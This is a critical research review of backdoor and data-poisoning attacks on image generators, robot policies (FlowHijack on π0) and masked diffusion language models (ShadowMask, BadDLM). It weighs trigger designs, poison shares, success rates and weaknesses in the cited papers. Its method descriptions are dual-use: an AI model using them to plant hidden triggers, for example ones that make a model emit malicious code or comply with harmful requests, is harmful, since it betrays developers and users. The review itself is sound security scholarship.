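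A data-only attacker can also put the trigger in a picture that steers the generator. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) describes such an attack on ControlNet. The attacker supplies a small part of the training data and has no access to the training process, the model's design or the finished system. In the poisoned examples, the steering picture contains a trigger and the attacker's image replaces the correct output. Unlike Pan and colleagues' garbage-truck example, this attack is a backdoor in the strict sense, because the model should work normally when the steering picture has no trigger.

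### Concepts with few examples

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that most things appear in only a small fraction of a huge data set. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of nouns each occurred in fewer than 0.04% of the captions, or 240,000 pictures. Even "dog" appeared in only about 0.1%. Shan and colleagues call this concept sparsity. Because of it, an attacker who wants to change what "dog" means to a model has to compete only with the pictures of dogs and related animals.

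They first tried plain mislabelling, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. For each of 121 objects and art styles, they trained a diffusion model from scratch on a million image-caption pairs, of which an average of 2,260 were clean examples related to the concept. When they added 500 mislabelled pictures to the training data, the model failed to show the requested concept 77% of the time according to a classifier and 82% according to human judges. With 1,000, the figures were 92% and 98%.

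These rates are much higher than the poison's share of the data. Five hundred poisoned pictures beside 2,260 clean ones make up 18% of the examples, so an ideal model would go wrong about 18% of the time. Part of the gap comes from how these figures were measured. Some of the 2,260 clean pictures have captions that only mention something related to the concept, and the success rate counts any image that does not show the requested concept, even if it does not show the attacker's choice. Clean models also failed up to 8% of the time, but these effects probably do not explain the whole difference. Pan and colleagues' models also produced more stamped pictures than their training data would suggest.

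Larger models were also vulnerable. Shan and colleagues took three trained models, including Stable Diffusion XL, and continued training them on 100,000 new pairs. Adding 750 mislabelled pictures made them fail 85% of the time, although the models had already seen an average of 986,000 examples related to the concept in their earlier training. If the new data had the same mix, it contained only about 160 related pictures, so the mislabelled pictures outnumbered them by more than four to one. The result therefore shows that new data can overwrite a concept a model has already learned, but not that 750 pictures could outweigh nearly a million in a single training run.

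Nightshade reduces the number of images needed to about 100. Its images look correct to a person, but small changes make a generator process them as something else. The images in each attack also closely resemble one another in the features the model uses, so they push the model in the same direction, whereas ordinary photographs vary and their effects partly cancel out. Nightshade may have worked where Pan and colleagues' correctly captioned poison did not because their distortions targeted a classifier instead of a generator.

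The number of poisoned images Nightshade needed grew in proportion to the clean data about the concept, averaging about 2% of it. Souly and colleagues found a near-constant number for language models. The difference is probably because Nightshade's images compete with clean examples that use the same words, while a rare trigger phrase has few or no clean examples to compete with.

Nightshade has no trigger by design. Its designers offer it to artists as a deterrent against companies that collect pictures without permission, and report 250,000 downloads in the first five days. The effect spreads to related words. With 200 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on the chosen concept, 94% on the most closely related words, and 5% on unrelated words. An attacker who wanted a hidden backdoor would try to avoid this spread. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) also describes data poisoning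 that works without a trigger.

### A picture rebuilt from its parts

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, planted a backdoor with a trigger using only poisoned training data. In their scenario, the attacker is a copyright owner who wants a model to reproduce a protected picture so they can sue the developer. The attacker puts each main element of the picture into several new images with accurate captions. None of these images is a near copy of the original. After training, a prompt that lists all the elements leads the model to recombine them into the protected picture.

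Here the model memorises links between phrases and visual elements, then combines several of them. Pan and colleagues looked for a more direct connection to memorisation by stamping pictures that had duplicates in the training set. The models then produced closer copies of their training images, but the share of generated images that showed a wrong object with the stamp rose by only 0.5 to 4.0 percentage points. With 1,000 generated images per setting, chance could account for most of that increase.

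Wang and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 20 target pictures in each of two settings. They counted an attack as successful when a copy detector scored the generated image's similarity to the target above 0.5. With 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 32.9% of trigger prompts for Pokémon pictures and 47.6% for pictures made with the image generator Midjourney. Ordinary prompts produced images of about the same quality as those from a model fine-tuned on clean data.

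The attack's success rate fell quickly as the number of clean images grew. With an average of 118 poisoned images, the attack worked 25.2% of the time when mixed with 5,000 clean images, 15.7% with 10,000, 4.6% with 30,000 and 1.1% with 60,000. One copy in about 90 attempts may be enough for a lawsuit, since the attacker can choose the best image, but that rate would be useless to someone who needs reliable control of the output.

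In these tests, the proportion of poisoned images mattered more than their number. The attack succeeded 3.7% of the time with 36 poisoned images among 10,000 clean ones, nearly as often as with 118 among 30,000. If all the models trained for the same number of steps, those with more clean data trained on each poisoned image less often, which may explain this. Another plausible explanation is that the phrases for the elements are ordinary language, so a larger data set contains more clean images that match them and counteract the poisoned ones.

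Of the data-only attacks on text-to-image models, this attack is the closest to a true backdoor, because the protected picture appears only after a specific prompt. But the trigger also describes the target picture, so the user gets roughly what the prompt asks for, whereas a more typical backdoor would produce something unrelated to the visible words. The attack shows that poisoned data can teach a model to produce a picture that never appeared whole in its training data, which is a narrower result than controlling its output for other prompts.

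The title's claim that stronger diffusion models are easier to backdoor rests on five versions of Stable Diffusion. From v1.1 to v1.4, the attack's success rate rose from 8.6% to 32.9% for Pokémon images and from 18.1% to 47.6% for Midjourney images, then dipped slightly for v1.5. Wang and colleagues reason that better models are better at combining several elements in one image, which the attack requires. That is plausible for this attack, but the versions differ mainly in how long they trained, so the result may not extend to other designs or to triggers that don't depend on combining elements.

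### The missing test on flow models

These results suggest that the attacker's access matters more than the type of model. An attacker who doesn't control training can still change what a generator produces through an input that the data set supplies. None of the attacks needs the freedom to choose the starting distribution, which Qi and Xu regard as the special weakness of flow models. Stable Diffusion 3 learns from captioned pictures just as earlier versions did, so there is no obvious reason its flow matching loss would protect it.

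An attacker who can change captions also faces limits. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) notes that developers are more likely to detect and filter out pictures with mismatched captions. Some developers also replace the original captions with automatic ones, which would remove an invisible character or a made-up word. This would not necessarily remove poison in the picture itself, and rewriting the captions barely weakened Nightshade. *The Alignment Illusion* also describes how an attacker could poison the captioning model.

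A limited search found no data-only attack on a flow-based image or video generator in work from 2025 and 2026. Lin and colleagues included only diffusion models in their benchmark and left video for future work. So nobody appears to have tested the prediction that flow and diffusion models are about equally vulnerable when the attacker controls only images and captions.

Such a test could still partly support Qi and Xu. The faster learning they report could matter to an attacker who can only contribute data, because that attacker doesn't control how long the model trains and may get only a few examples past the filters. If a flow model learned a rare caption from 50 pictures and an otherwise identical diffusion model needed 200, the flow model would be more exposed to outsiders in practice.

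## Triggers in prompts and camera images

When a user runs a published model, their own software draws the starting noise, so a trigger in that noise is unlikely to appear. A trigger in a prompt or a camera image can still reach the model in ordinary use.

Altered models have many chances to spread. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how independent parties fine-tune the same image model one after another and pass it on, which makes the result hard to verify. Triggers can also reach a model without the attacker present. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that people copy prompts from untrusted sources and that prompt-rewriting tools can insert an unusual character.

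### Redirecting the prompt

A text-to-image system has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into a set of numbers called an embedding, and an image network, which the embedding steers. Write E(p) for the embedding of a prompt p, so that the velocity field of a flow model is v(x, t, E(p)). An attacker can leave the image network alone and train an altered encoder E′ to meet two conditions:

E′(p) ≈ E(p) for ordinary prompts

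E′(p with the trigger) ≈ E(target prompt)

When the trigger is present, the image network receives the embedding of the target prompt and generates what it normally would for that prompt, whatever the starting noise. The attacker needs only text for this training. Neither training condition involves noise, time or velocity, so the method should work equally well whether the image network was trained with diffusion or flow matching.

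Chen and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The model is flow-based, as Qi and Xu note, although Chen and colleagues call it a diffusion model. The paper cited for its design has "rectified flow" in its title. Its three text encoders, two versions of CLIP and the much larger T5-XXL, have 5.6 billion parameters in total. The trigger was a Cyrillic "o" in place of the Latin letter, which looks the same to a reader.

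The number of encoders the attacker had to alter depended on the target. Altering one CLIP encoder was enough to replace a dog with another object 100% of the time. Changing the picture's style required altering both CLIP encoders. Replacing the whole scene required altering all three encoders, probably because an unaltered encoder still passes on a description of the original scene. Success was only 70% with T5-XXL unaltered, compared with 98% when it was altered too. Changing an action, such as pointing to touching, succeeded only 76% of the time even with all three encoders altered.

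Chen and colleagues then froze the encoders and trained small add-on matrices, which contained between 0.11% and 0.20% as many parameters as the three encoders. The success rates hardly changed. They also ran this version of the attack on two older models:

| Model | Training of the image network | Text encoders | Whole scene | Object | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion | 1 | 98% | 100% | 97% |
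| Stable Diffusion XL | Diffusion | 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Flow matching | 3 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The figures for the older models come from a single target of each kind, while those for Stable Diffusion 3 are averages over four or five. This is still the closest available comparison of diffusion and flow models under the same attack, and the results are about equal. The attack never changes a velocity field, so the results provide little evidence about how easily one learns a backdoor. But they show that flow matching offers no protection when the backdoor is in a component that both kinds of system use.

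The attack barely changed the quality of ordinary pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, whose FID was 24.46 before the attack and between 24.29 and 25.01 after it. Chen and colleagues also measured how well pictures matched ordinary prompts, but this measure looks unreliable. The clean model scored about 15, about half its score of 31 for the whole-scene targets, which may mean the evaluation paired pictures with the wrong prompts.

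### Changing a few layers

An attacker can instead leave the encoder alone and alter the image network's response to the trigger. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this in *BadBlocks* by fine-tuning a few layers near the network's output. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, these layers held 18 million of the system's 1,066 million parameters, or 1.7%. They contribute to the noise estimate at every sampling step, so a small change that depends on the trigger can push the image towards the target repeatedly.

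The triggers were unusual characters or a fixed phrase, and the target was a specific image. The attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5, Stable Diffusion v2.1 and Realistic Vision v4.0. FID rose from 17.98 to 18.78 on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and fell slightly on the other two. One pass through 20,000 samples took 1.4 hours on a single GPU, compared with 7.5 hours for an attack that trains the whole image network. *STEDiff* (Pan, 2026) reports a speed-up of up to 15 times from exploiting redundancy across weights and time steps.

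All three models in *BadBlocks* learn to predict noise. None is flow-based, so the results do not show whether such a small part of a flow model could hold a backdoor. The paper's text and a figure caption name different minimum combinations of layers, so it is also unclear which layers matter most. When less than 10% of the training data was poisoned, the altered layers produced only crude versions of the target.

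The attack evaded a detector designed for prompt triggers. Wu and colleagues also kept the usual diffusion loss, which is further evidence that a prompt trigger doesn't require a special loss. Their control of the training made the attack more efficient and limited the changes to the weights.

### Backdoors passed on through generated pictures

A backdoored generator can pass its backdoor on to classifiers that developers train on its pictures, as in *Data-Chain Backdoor* and the work of Aiken and colleagues. Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2026) warn of a "backdoor pandemic" in *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*, since many developers may use the same generator.

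Their attack, Eidolon, has two triggers. The first is a word in the prompt, such as "ct" for "cat". When a developer who wants cat pictures makes this typo, the generator draws a dog with a particular visual pattern, and the developer files the picture under "cat". A classifier trained on such pictures learns to associate the pattern with cats. The pattern is the second trigger. When it appears on a picture of a dog, the classifier labels the picture as a cat. Al Nahian and colleagues stress that the attacker plays no part in training the classifier, but someone still has to put the pattern on the pictures the classifier is given after deployment.

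The attack works well once enough of the prompts contain the first trigger. Al Nahian and colleagues planted the backdoor in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and trained classifiers of twelve designs on generated pictures and a small number of real ones. In one test, the trigger consisted of rare words typical of captions for the target class. Seven classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 classes gave the attacker's label 98.5% of the time on average. The generated pictures also raised accuracy on clean images by two to three percentage points, which would give a developer a reason to use them.

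The case for natural activation is weaker. In the experiments, Al Nahian and colleagues inserted the trigger words into prompts at a fixed rate, usually 5%. To justify the misspellings, they cite evidence that people make about 2.5 to 3 spelling mistakes per 100 words. They also tested lower rates with 10,000 generated pictures:

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Attack success rate of the classifier |
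|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50.3% |
| 1% | 83.5% |
| 2% | 94.2% |
| 5% | 99.7% |

Ordinary typing errors might not reach even the lowest of these rates. If cats are one of ten classes, a tenth of the prompts contain the word "cat". At three mistakes per 100 words, about 0.3% of all prompts would misspell it, and only some of those would contain the misspelling the attacker chose. A developer who needs thousands of pictures will also probably fill in a template automatically, so a misspelling would appear in every prompt for the class or in none. Rare words are a more plausible trigger when a language model writes the prompts, but Al Nahian and colleagues also chose how often those words appeared.

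The attack by Aiken and colleagues doesn't depend on prompts, because its triggers fall within the model's normal range of inputs. The researchers leave for future work attacks that make a classifier mistake one chosen class for another.

Al Nahian and colleagues also attacked Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a flow-based generator. The resulting classifier mistook birds for cats 91.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the attack through Stable Diffusion v2.1. The flow-based model was also harder to work with. At first, the pattern leaked into ordinary pictures, so the researchers had to add a loss term that preserved normal behaviour, and even then some pictures came out grainy. These results count against the idea that flow models are natural targets, but the difficulty may have nothing to do with flow matching, because Stable Diffusion 3 also has a different network design from the older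 models and the test covered only one pair of classes.

### From a camera image to a movement

The trigger for a backdoor in a robot can be an object in front of the camera. A flow matching policy such as π0 turns noise into a chunk of movement, a table of numbers with a row for each joint or other control and a column for each time step. Its velocity field depends on the camera images, the written instruction and the robot's position, much as an image generator's depends on the caption.

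The first Euler step moves the noise towards the average movement that people demonstrated in that situation, and later steps refine this rough plan. If the training data pairs scenes containing a trigger with a malicious movement, the ideal field for those scenes leads to that movement instead.

*FlowHijack* (CVPR 2026) presents a backdoor of this kind in π0. The attacker has full access to the model, fine-tunes it with an altered loss, and publishes the result as an improved version. The loss has three terms. The first is the usual flow matching loss, a squared error, on clean demonstrations. The second is the same error on poisoned demonstrations, applied only to the early part of the path from noise to movement. The third keeps the speed of the triggered movement close to normal.

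The researchers tried two kinds of malicious movement. Pose-locking sends the arm to a fixed position whatever the task. Initial-perturbation adds a small constant offset to the correct movement, so the gripper closes just beside the object, which looks more like an ordinary error than sabotage.

The triggers were everyday sights, either the state of an object, such as a cup turned upside down, or something in the background, such as a potted plant. For comparison, the researchers also used a conspicuous white patch. They decided against triggers in the written instruction because the text seemed to have little effect on what π0 did. It still opened the drawer when they added "with cup" to the instruction, and it still put a bowl on a plate when they deleted the word "bowl". But these were only two examples, both with a clean model, and fine-tuning could teach a model to respond to a word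 that had no effect before.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. The experiments used 40 of its tasks in four groups, and *FlowHijack* reports each group separately. The table gives the attack success rate, which the researchers define as the share of tasks that fail when the trigger is present.

| Trigger | Malicious movement | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Object | Spatial |
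|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | Fixed pose | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| White patch | Offset | 86.7% | 93.1% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| State of an object | Fixed pose | 57.8% | 100% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| State of an object | Offset | 64.4% | 100% | 73.1% | 91.1% |
| Background | Fixed pose | 88.9% | 97.8% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Background | Offset | 88.9% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |

The headline figure of "up to 100%" is accurate, but the everyday triggers worked only 58% to 73% of the time in several settings. Most of the rates are multiples of 1/45, which suggests that each comes from about 45 trials, so differences of a few points mean little.

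Without a trigger, the backdoored policies did nearly as well as the clean one. Task success fell by less than 3.5 percentage points in 22 of the 24 settings, and by 1.7 points on average. The two larger losses, of 5.4 and 6.1 points, were on LIBERO-10, where the clean policy also had its lowest success rate.

The attack success rate counts any failure, so it doesn't show whether the arm went to the attacker's fixed pose or merely dropped the object. In one ablation (a test that removes part of the method), the researchers removed the usual flow matching loss. The resulting policy failed every task with or without the trigger, so its attack success rate was 100%.

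A clean policy should not have an attack success rate of zero either, since it fails 14.8% of LIBERO-10 tasks without any trigger. Yet when the researchers removed the loss on poisoned demonstrations, they reported an attack success rate of 0.0% on all four task groups, although the policy still failed 15.6% of LIBERO-10 tasks without the trigger. Either they counted differently in that test or the figures are wrong. They also reported no test of the original π0 with the trigger object in view, which would show how many failures come from an unfamiliar scene alone. These problems matter less where the attack success rate is near 100%, because the clean policy almost never fails on the Goal, Object and Spatial tasks.

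The backdoor depended on the cup's orientation, not just its presence. On the Goal tasks, an upside-down cup triggered it at least 95% of the time in three different positions and at sizes from half to twice the original. When the cup was upright or on its side, tasks failed only about 10% of the time.

A trigger such as an upside-down cup meets Aiken and colleagues' requirement that a backdoor can activate naturally. An outsider can turn a cup over deliberately, but someone washing up can also do it without knowing about the backdoor. This makes the backdoor easier to discover by accident, because an owner may notice that the robot keeps failing when a cup is upside down. An attacker would have to choose a trigger common enough to occur where the robot works but rare enough to be absent from its tests.

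*FlowHijack* also tests the attack on a real Franka arm, with π0 fine-tuned for five desk tasks and five kitchen tasks using ten demonstrations each. A white bag in the background made the arm stop short of an ink bottle in one task, and a covered cup made it miss the rim of a bowl in another. The paper reports that the backdoored policies consistently failed when the trigger was present, but gives no success rates or numbers of trials. The tests therefore show that the attack can work outside a simulator, but not how reliably.

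### Whether an early error decides the movement

*FlowHijack* attributes its results to an error near the start of the path. According to the paper, the equation solver "naturally amplifies" this error until the arm ends up in the wrong place, even though the later part of the velocity field stays largely unchanged. A simple case casts doubt on this explanation.

Suppose the correct movement is a single number, 1, the attacker wants 2, and the starting noise is 0. A clean path runs straight from 0 to 1 and is at 0.4 after 40% of the way. If the backdoor directs this first 40% toward 2, the point reaches 0.8 instead. The clean field then takes over, and its velocity at 0.8 leads to 1, because 1 is the only movement in its training data. The later steps therefore cover the remaining 0.2 and remove the error completely.

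Real demonstrations vary, so some of the error would remain. If the correct movements follow a bell curve around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the clean field reduces the error of 0.4 to about 0.07. An early error grows only if the demonstrated movements are spread widely enough.

An early push can decide the outcome when there are several separate movements to choose from. In the earlier toy case, with data at −1 and +1, a path that started at 0.8 ended at +1, but an early push past zero would have sent it to −1. Images offer many such choices, which fits Bertrand and colleagues' finding that the first 40% of the path largely fixed the picture. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (Zhai, 2025) also reports that trigger words in image models markedly change the network's activity in the early steps. These results support the milder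 claim, also in *FlowHijack*, that early steps set the overall plan and later ones refine it.

Even so, a clean later field can only lead to movements like those in the clean demonstrations, which need not include the attacker's fixed pose. The trigger therefore probably changes the later field too. The loss would not prevent this, because the clean demonstrations mostly lack the trigger and so do little to constrain the field when it appears. What the network learns about the trigger at early times could carry over to later ones.

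The researchers tested the explanation only indirectly, by varying how much of the path the malicious loss covered. On the Goal tasks, attack success was 23.9% when the loss covered the first tenth of the path, 57.4% when it covered the first fifth, and 100% for each longer stretch they tried, from two fifths to four fifths. If the solver strongly amplified early errors, a short stretch should have been enough. The researchers attribute the low figures to too little training signal, but every poisoned example adds to the loss however short the stretch is. The results are at least as consistent with the field later in the path correcting early errors.

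They did not try applying a malicious loss only to the late part of the path. A more direct test would run the backdoored policy for the first part of the path and the clean policy for the rest, much as Bertrand and colleagues switched between two fields. If the arm still failed, the early error would be enough to explain the failure. Until someone runs this test, the explanation based on early errors is a hypothesis.

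### What the altered loss adds

The same ablations are relevant to whether the attacker needs to control the training. If the malicious loss covered the whole path, it would be the ordinary flow matching loss on poisoned demonstrations, apart from its weight and the choice of times. The attack worked as well when the loss covered four fifths of the path as when it covered two fifths. Removing the term that controls speed also barely changed attack success, which went from 64.4% to 66.7% on LIBERO-10 and stayed at 100% on the Goal tasks.

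Ordinary training on poisoned demonstrations would therefore probably plant a similar backdoor, and anyone who contributes recordings to a shared data set might be able to plant one this way. *FlowHijack* does not test this. It says that 10% of the demonstrations were poisoned, or five of the 50 for each task. But its printed procedure makes a poisoned copy of every clean example, so the results don't show how many recordings an outsider would need.

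The comparison with BadVLA, an older attack, leaves the same gap. BadVLA was designed for robot policies that produce movements as a series of tokens, and *FlowHijack* adapted it to π0. It worked at least 95% of the time with the white patch, but only 11% to 15% of the time with everyday triggers on the Goal and Spatial tasks. *FlowHijack* presents this as a reason to attack the velocity field directly. But BadVLA only teaches the model to represent triggered and clean scenes differently, without specifying what the robot should do. Its low success rate with everyday triggers suggests that a backdoor works better when the training data specifies a movement, and plain data poisoning would also specify one.

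The experiments also do not show that flow matching makes a robot easier to attack. The researchers tested one policy and left diffusion policies to future work. A diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations would receive the same camera images, including those of the upside-down cup.

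## Masked diffusion language models

Qi and Xu's argument depends on the freedom to choose where generation starts. A masked diffusion language model always starts from fully masked text, which cannot contain a hidden pattern. But an attacker who controls training can give the model a second starting state, as Cao and colleagues did in May 2026 with an attack called ShadowMask. The attack masks clean examples as usual, but replaces the tokens of poisoned examples with a mixture of masks and copies of a trigger word.

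### A second way to corrupt a text

In ordinary training, a token survives to time t with probability α_t and is otherwise a mask. For a poisoned example, ShadowMask divides the mask's probability between the mask and the trigger. If κ is the trigger's share, the token at one position is

- still the target's token with probability α_t
- the trigger with probability (1 − α_t) · κ
- a mask with probability (1 − α_t) · (1 − κ)

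Suppose κ is 0.25 and α_t has fallen to 0.4. The token then has a 40% chance of being intact, a 15% chance of being the trigger and a 45% chance of being a mask. At t = 1, none of the target remains, and the text is about one quarter triggers and three quarters masks.

Generation reverses this process. Suppose α_t = 1 − t, the position holds a trigger at t = 0.6, and the next step goes to t = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the trigger has a 16.7% chance of becoming the target's token, a 12.5% chance of becoming a mask, and a 70.8% chance of staying a trigger. The 16.7% comes from (0.6 − 0.5)/0.6, which is also the chance that a mask becomes a token in an ordinary model, so the attack doesn't change how fast the text fills in.

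The loss also changes little. It is still cross-entropy weighted by 1/t, but for poisoned examples the sum covers trigger positions as well as masked positions. As with other models trained on this loss, the network can learn both the clean and the poisoned mapping if the input shows which one applies.

A clean text at t = 1 never contains the trigger, so an ideal network could identify a poisoned text from a single copy. Few poisoned texts would lack one. Even with a κ of 0.01, only 0.99^512, or 0.6%, of starting states would contain no trigger in a sequence of 512 tokens, the length Cao and colleagues used. The argument about source distributions therefore applies mathematically to text, and the two sources are easier to tell apart than two overlapping kinds of Gaussian noise.

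### What the experiments start from

The experiments don't follow the derivation closely. In their runs with a small model of 139 million parameters, Cao and colleagues set κ to 1, so every corrupted token in a poisoned example became the trigger. The second starting state was one word repeated throughout the text. These runs did not test a mixture of masks and triggers.

For the tests, Cao and colleagues filled the sequence with masks rather than the repeated word, put one copy of the trigger at a random place in the first half, and let the model fill in the rest. The model had been trained on poisoned texts full of triggers, but in the tests it had to respond to a single one among masks. BadDiffusion has a similar gap between training and use.

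ShadowMask therefore has a condition trigger at inference time. The second starting state is used only during training, and the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the victim's sampler. Aiken and colleagues' objection to noise triggers does not apply, because a user can type the trigger word or paste text that contains it.

This also leaves open why the attack succeeded. The network may have learned a path from a second source to the target, as the derivation describes. It may instead have formed an unusually strong link between one word and the target, because that word filled every corrupted position of the poisoned examples. Running the attack with several values of κ would help separate the two explanations.

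### How often ShadowMask succeeds

Cao and colleagues trained the small model on two English text datasets, WikiText-103 and OpenWebText, using two trigger-target pairs. One target was a sentence of the kind used to hijack chatbots, and the other was a short destructive computer command. An output counted as a success only if it began with the exact target tokens. They compared ShadowMask with a data-poisoning baseline they designed, which puts the trigger in the first half of a text and the target at the start of the second half, without changing the training procedure.

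They ran both attacks during pretraining, where the model learned from scratch on partly poisoned data, and during fine-tuning, where they updated about 45% of a clean model's parameters. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the two collections and two targets.

| Poison share | ShadowMask, pretraining | Data poisoning, pretraining | ShadowMask, fine-tuning | Data poisoning, fine-tuning |
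|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79–100% | 0–9% | 34–90% | 0–1% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 63–93% | 88–98% | 0–37% |
| 1% | 93–100% | 72–93% | 90–100% | 2–84% |
| 2.5% | 100% | 86–98% | 91–98% | 41–91% |

The claim of nearly 100% success with 0.1% of the training data poisoned holds for three of the four pretraining runs, and the fourth reached 79%. In fine-tuning, about 1% of the data had to be poisoned before all four success rates were at least 90%. The models never produced the target without the trigger.

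The effect on ordinary text is less clear. Cao and colleagues measured the fluency of generated text by its perplexity under a separate language model, where lower is better. Models pretrained with ShadowMask had perplexities 3% to 9% higher than the clean model's on WikiText-103 and 9% to 23% higher on OpenWebText. But the clean models were trained for 100,000 and 200,000 steps and the backdoored ones for only 75,000, which may account for part of the difference. Some of the printed values also look like copying errors. For example, two of the baseline's perplexities are the same to two decimal places on both datasets.

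A test on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a question-answering model, is closer to ordinary use. The question stays visible during training and generation, and the model fills in only the answer. ShadowMask succeeded 100% of the time. Another language model graded answers to 256 clean questions. The share that passed was 85.3% after clean fine-tuning and 82.0% after the attack, a difference of about eight answers that could easily be chance.

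Using fewer sampling steps did not weaken the backdoor. One of the small models produced the target every time at each setting from 32 to 1,024 steps, while the perplexity of its ordinary text rose from 10.7 at 1,024 steps to 22.3 at 32. The likely reason is that a model filling many positions in one step chooses each token independently. This produces words that do not fit together in ordinary prose, but a fixed target has only one right token for each position, so independent choices can still reproduce it.

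The backdoor also seems to act early. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the trigger's influence on the output usually peaked within the first eight of 128 steps. They also planted ShadowMask in four larger models, again with κ at 1, and its average success rate in each was between 96% and 99%. Their team includes members of the ShadowMask team and of the team behind BadDLM, a second attack on these models, so this is not quite an independent replication.

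### Whether the baseline is a fair test

Cao and colleagues state that ShadowMask needs control of the training. An attacker who only adds examples can also backdoor a masked diffusion language model (MDLM), though with more poison than ShadowMask needs. In their experiments, the data-poisoning baseline succeeded between 63% and 93% of the time with 0.5% of the pretraining data poisoned. These results do not support their claim that data poisoning is "ineffective against MDLMs", which they use partly to defend ShadowMask's need for control of the training.

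The baseline looks weakest when the length of the target varies. For this comparison, Cao and colleagues pretrained on WikiText-103 with a 1% share and used two trigger words:

| Length of target | Data poisoning, first trigger | Data poisoning, second trigger | ShadowMask, first trigger | ShadowMask, second trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.6% | 0% | 100% | 87.5% |
| 5 tokens | 98.4% | 87.5% | 100% | 90.6% |
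| 26 tokens | 89.1% | 85.9% | 95.3% | 100% |
| 36 tokens | 53.1% | 24.2% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's text gives 95% for ShadowMask on the 36-token target, compared with 53% for data poisoning. Its table lists ShadowMask at 100% for that target and 95% for the 26-token target, so the 95% in the text probably comes from the wrong row.

Exact matching may exaggerate the difficulty of the longest target. A model that got each of 36 tokens right 98.3% of the time, independently, would reproduce the whole target only 54% of the time. The baseline's 53% may therefore greatly understate its success for an attacker who wants a usable instruction rather than a perfect copy.

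The failure with a single token is more surprising, since the shortest target should be the easiest. One possible explanation is that the target contributes very little to the loss, because it is one of 254 output tokens in each poisoned example and the rest are ordinary text. It is unclear whether ShadowMask's examples had the same form. According to an appendix, both methods put the target in front of ordinary text, but in the printed procedure for ShadowMask, the target replaces the whole output.

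Random masking may put the baseline at a further disadvantage. The printed procedure corrupts every position, including the one with the trigger. Under an even schedule, the baseline's only trigger is masked half the time, and those examples train the model to produce the target without it. In ShadowMask, a corrupted trigger becomes another trigger, so a trigger is always visible.

The baseline is a good control because it changes only the corruption and keeps the model, the optimiser and the number of steps the same. It gives a lower bound on what a data contributor could achieve, because it uses one kind of poisoned example and nobody tried to improve it. The results also vary in ways that the poison share can't explain. With the longer target on OpenWebText, data poisoning succeeded 93% of the time at a 0.5% share, 72% at 1% and 86% at 2.5%. Measuring success on 128 texts would account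 for an error of about four points, so the remaining variation probably comes from the training runs.

Cao and colleagues report no data-poisoning baseline on LLaDA, where the trigger stays visible in the question. But they note that an earlier attack, in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026), used ordinary data poisoning. That attack put its triggers in pictures and worked well enough for the researchers to build a defence against it.

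### Hiding the target more often

*BadDLM* (Zhai, Ji and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, changes how often training masks particular tokens and leaves the all-mask starting state unchanged. In each poisoned answer, the attack marks the tokens that carry the target, such as a brand name or an inserted line of code, and masks them more often than the rest.

They arrive at this by way of the loss. Suppose that training masks each token with probability r. They first give more weight to masking patterns that cover more of the marked tokens, multiplying the weight by e^λ for each marked token that is masked, and then rescale the weights so that they average 1. They prove that this has the same effect as keeping the ordinary loss and masking the marked tokens with probability

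r′ = r · e^λ / (1 − r + r · e^λ)

The odds r′/(1 − r′) are e^λ times the odds r/(1 − r). For example, tripling the odds raises a masking rate from 50% to 75%, or from 20% to 43%. Clean examples have no marked tokens, so training on them stays the same.

The masking rate could matter because the model has little need of the trigger when it can guess the hidden part of the target from the visible part. With a five-token target and a masking rate of 50%, it can usually do this, since all five tokens are hidden at once only 3% of the time. At 75%, all five are hidden 24% of the time, and the trigger is then the main clue to what belongs there. Zhai and colleagues say more generally that random masking dilutes the signal from the poisoned examples.

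LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-Instruct-7B were fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, 400 of which were poisoned with a single-word trigger. The four targets were a brand name in shopping advice, a hostile tone, compliance with harmful requests, and malicious code in an otherwise correct program.

| Method | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0–2.7% | 0–5.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data | 38.5–52.4% | 45.1–53.8% |
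| Training on poisoned preferences | 65.2–76.4% | 63.8–70.9% |
| BadDLM | 91.2–94.8% | 90.5–94.1% |

BadDLM lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by at most 0.2 points. The preference method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered them by about one point. Longer phrases and combinations of separate words also worked as triggers for BadDLM on LLaDA, with success rates between 86% and 95%.

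GPT-5 marked some of the target tokens and later judged whether two of the four attacks had succeeded, so the judging is not fully independent. Wang and colleagues tested the released models with another judge and found success rates of 87% to 100%, which suggests that the choice of judge made little difference overall.

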